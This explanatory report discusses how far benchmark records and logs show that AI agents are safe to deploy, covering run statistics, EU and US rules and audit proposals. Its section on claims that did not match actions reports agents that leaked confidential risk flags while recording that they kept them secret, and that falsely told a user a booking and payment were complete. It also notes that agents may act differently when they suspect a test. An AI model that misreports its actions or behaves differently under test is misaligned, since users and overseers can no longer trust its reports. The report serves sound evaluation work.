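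These findings don't establish how often the problem affects rule-based benchmarks, though an agent that operates an aircraft through text commands has good reason to suspect a simulation. Evaluators can test for this by running the same tasks in two versions, one more realistic than the other. If violations are more common in the more realistic version, the original record was too favorable.

A simulated user can make a test unrealistic in other ways. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model playing the user began to act as the assistant. In one Korean run, the agent honestly reported that it could not find the reservation details, and the simulated user replied with made-up details, including a confirmation number and a price. The agent then continued using this false information, which a real customer would be unlikely to supply.

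### Claims that did not match actions

In the joint test, some agents also reported doing things they had not done. In a refund scenario, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags to the customer. It then sent the customer a message listing them, including a "critical" risk level, and afterwards recorded that it had kept them confidential.

In a booking scenario, an agent clicked the payment button and reported a message confirming the payment. The tool output contained no such message, and the browser was still on the payment page. The agent added two flights to the calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

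During a test, evaluators can catch these false reports by comparing the agent's messages with its logged actions. In one case, the judge noticed that a welcome email mentioned an attached handbook although the agent had attached nothing. A customer usually sees only the agent's message and might not discover the missing booking until they reach the airport. A company that relies on an agent's reports therefore needs to make the same comparison after deployment.

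### How much 219 clean runs can show

If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce a clean record.

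*AeroCopilotBench* ran each of its 73 tasks three times, for 219 runs per model. For a model with no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate depends on how much new information the repeats contain. If a model always behaved the same way on a given task, the three runs would count as one. The 73 tasks are variations on 12 scenarios, so in the most pessimistic case there are only 12 independent observations.

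| What counts as independent | n | Upper bound per run | Violations in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 219 | 1.4% | 136 |
| Every task | 73 | 4.0% | 402 |
| Every scenario | 12 | 22.1% | 2,209 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. An agent that never breaks a rule would also have a clean record, so the 219 runs show only that the expected number of violations in 10,000 uses is probably between 0 and 136. The lender in Guda and colleagues' study handled about 100 applications a day before it introduced agents, and at that pace 10,000 uses would take about 100 days.

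The repeats in *AeroCopilotBench* seem to add some information, but less than new tasks would. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs. If its three runs on a task always had the same result, it would have succeeded in all three on 72.6% of tasks. If every run were an independent attempt at an equally hard task, the figure would be 0.726³, or 38%. The measured figure was 53.4%. Violations may follow a different pattern from successes, but this suggests that the right bound for 219 clean runs lies between the one calculated by counting runs and the one calculated by counting tasks.

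No model in the benchmark had a clean record. If Gemini's runs are independent, its single violation raises the bound from 1.4% to about 2.1%, or about 215 violations in 10,000 uses. Because Gemini had the fewest violations of 12 models, its record may be partly due to luck, as with the best of the 20 versions.

The bound for a particular rule can be much weaker, because it depends only on runs in which the agent could have broken that rule. If 30 of the 219 runs offered that opportunity, a clean record gives a bound of 9.5% per opportunity. An evaluator would need about 30,000 independent clean runs to show with the same confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs.

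More runs don't help if the test differs from real use. Model B's 60 clean runs on Singapore's six scenarios put an upper bound of 4.9% on its failure rate, but it failed 40% of the time on Korea's six. The bound applies to further runs of the same kind. More runs on Singapore's scenarios would have lowered it without making it more relevant to Korea's.

### What the law asks of deployed systems

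Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's guide, lists three purposes for these logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support monitoring after the system is on the market, and to let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Guda and colleagues add that this organisation must keep the logs for at least six months. A benchmark record ends before the system is deployed, so it cannot fulfil this duty.

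The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Use of AI | When the logging duty applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through separate machinery rules, once the Commission has amended them |

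A system already on the market before its date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

For medical devices, the Act applies alongside the existing device regulations, and the Commission can limit duties that those regulations already cover equally well. The amendment also lets developers of high-risk AI for such products test it in real-world conditions, with safeguards, before it goes on the market. These trials could provide evidence that tests in a simulated hospital can't.

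For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to write the Act's high-risk requirements, which include logging, into the machinery rules. The amendment also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it only to improve performance. An agent's legal duties therefore depend partly on its declared purpose.

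A lender can't use a thousand clean test cases to explain why it refused credit to a particular applicant, but in the United States it must give that applicant the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2023 on how this applies to AI and withdrew it in 2025, but the rule has not changed.

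Ordinary operational logs may not explain an agent's decisions. Guda and colleagues found that the available agent software produced logs good enough for debugging, but none could supply the reasons for a decision without additional work. Their own system logged tool calls, but nobody could match the logs to the applicants' cases. They solved this by attaching a case number to every call, so that an auditor could reconstruct a decision from that number alone. They also prove formally that their check of the reconstructed evidence works, but the proof assumes that agents cannot bypass the logged tool connection.

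American bank supervisors offer little specific guidance on testing agents. Their revised guidance on model risk, published in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models "are novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management instead.

### What proposed standards add

The companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus, which is not binding, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and, more ambitiously, the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and use them to respond to incidents.

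Another principle in the Consensus is that an agent should pass an evaluation before release, suited to its autonomy and the sensitivity of its work. A further principle is that continuous monitoring should check, for as long as the agent is in use, that the properties established in testing still hold, because the agent's memory, inputs and environment all change.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes linked records of the user's instructions, the agent's actions, any delegation to other agents, and changes in permissions. The user's system, the agent and the outside service would each keep their own records. A typical payment log, by contrast, shows that a payment took place but not what the user had asked for or who approved it. The proposal was a working draft that expired in November 2026, so it is not a standard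 that anyone can certify against.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* likewise argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. Benchmarks seldom capture this confusion, since a program usually takes the person's place, as in the test of the Greek power network.

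These requirements suggest a division of labor between the two kinds of record.

| Need | Test record | Operational log |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents on identical tasks | Yes | No |
| See how an agent handles rare emergencies | Yes | Seldom, because few occur |
| Find out whether the log format is sufficient | Yes, before anyone depends on it | Often too late |
| Explain a decision about a particular person | No | Yes |
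| Meet the duty in Article 12 | No | Yes |
| Notice that a policy or the type of user has changed | No | Yes, if someone monitors it |
| Show who approved a real action | No | Yes, if it includes approvals |

### Useful evidence or false assurance?

Test records are valuable mainly because some mistakes are too dangerous to discover in use. An airline can't wait for a dozen engine fires to find out how an agent responds, but a simulator can produce them in an afternoon. A single confirmed violation, such as opening the vents during a fire, can also be enough to show that an agent isn't ready, without 30,000 runs.

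Traceable records are more useful than a bare success rate for judging deployment because they show what the test left out. A hospital that reads the list of rules can see, for example, that none of them mentions kidney function, and add its own cases. It can also use the test runs to practise an audit and find out whether the logs would let it explain a decision about a real patient.

The case against these records is that many people will see only a headline such as "No violations in 219 runs", which sounds like a statement about the agent in general but covers only the listed rules in one simulated environment. The identifiers, signed logs and itemised deductions that make the record trustworthy can also make it look like a safety certificate, even when the publication says it is not one, as *ADMITBench* does. Developers have a commercial reason to encourage this reading and to keep trying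 versions until one produces a clean record.

A good record may also lead people to supervise the agent less. The Singapore Consensus reports that users who receive many approval requests begin to approve them without looking, and it recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is sensible if the evidence comes from extensive use, but an agent with 219 clean runs could still commit more than 100 violations in its next 10,000 uses. An organisation that removed its human checks because of those runs might be less safe than if it had never seen the test results.

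Both arguments are right about different uses of the record. A record that shows violations is strong evidence for rejecting an agent. A clean record is reasonable evidence for starting a supervised trial, but weak evidence for removing supervision. To discourage the last use, benchmark publishers can report the upper bound and the number of opportunities to break each rule beside the violation count, and list known hazards that the rules don't cover.

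A supervised trial can then supply evidence from the organisation's own users, policies and software, which the benchmark lacks. After 3,000 independent uses with complete logs and no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate falls to 0.1%. Supervisors have to log every mistake they prevent as a violation by the agent. Otherwise, the organisation will justify removing supervision with a result that only shows how safe the agent is when supervised.
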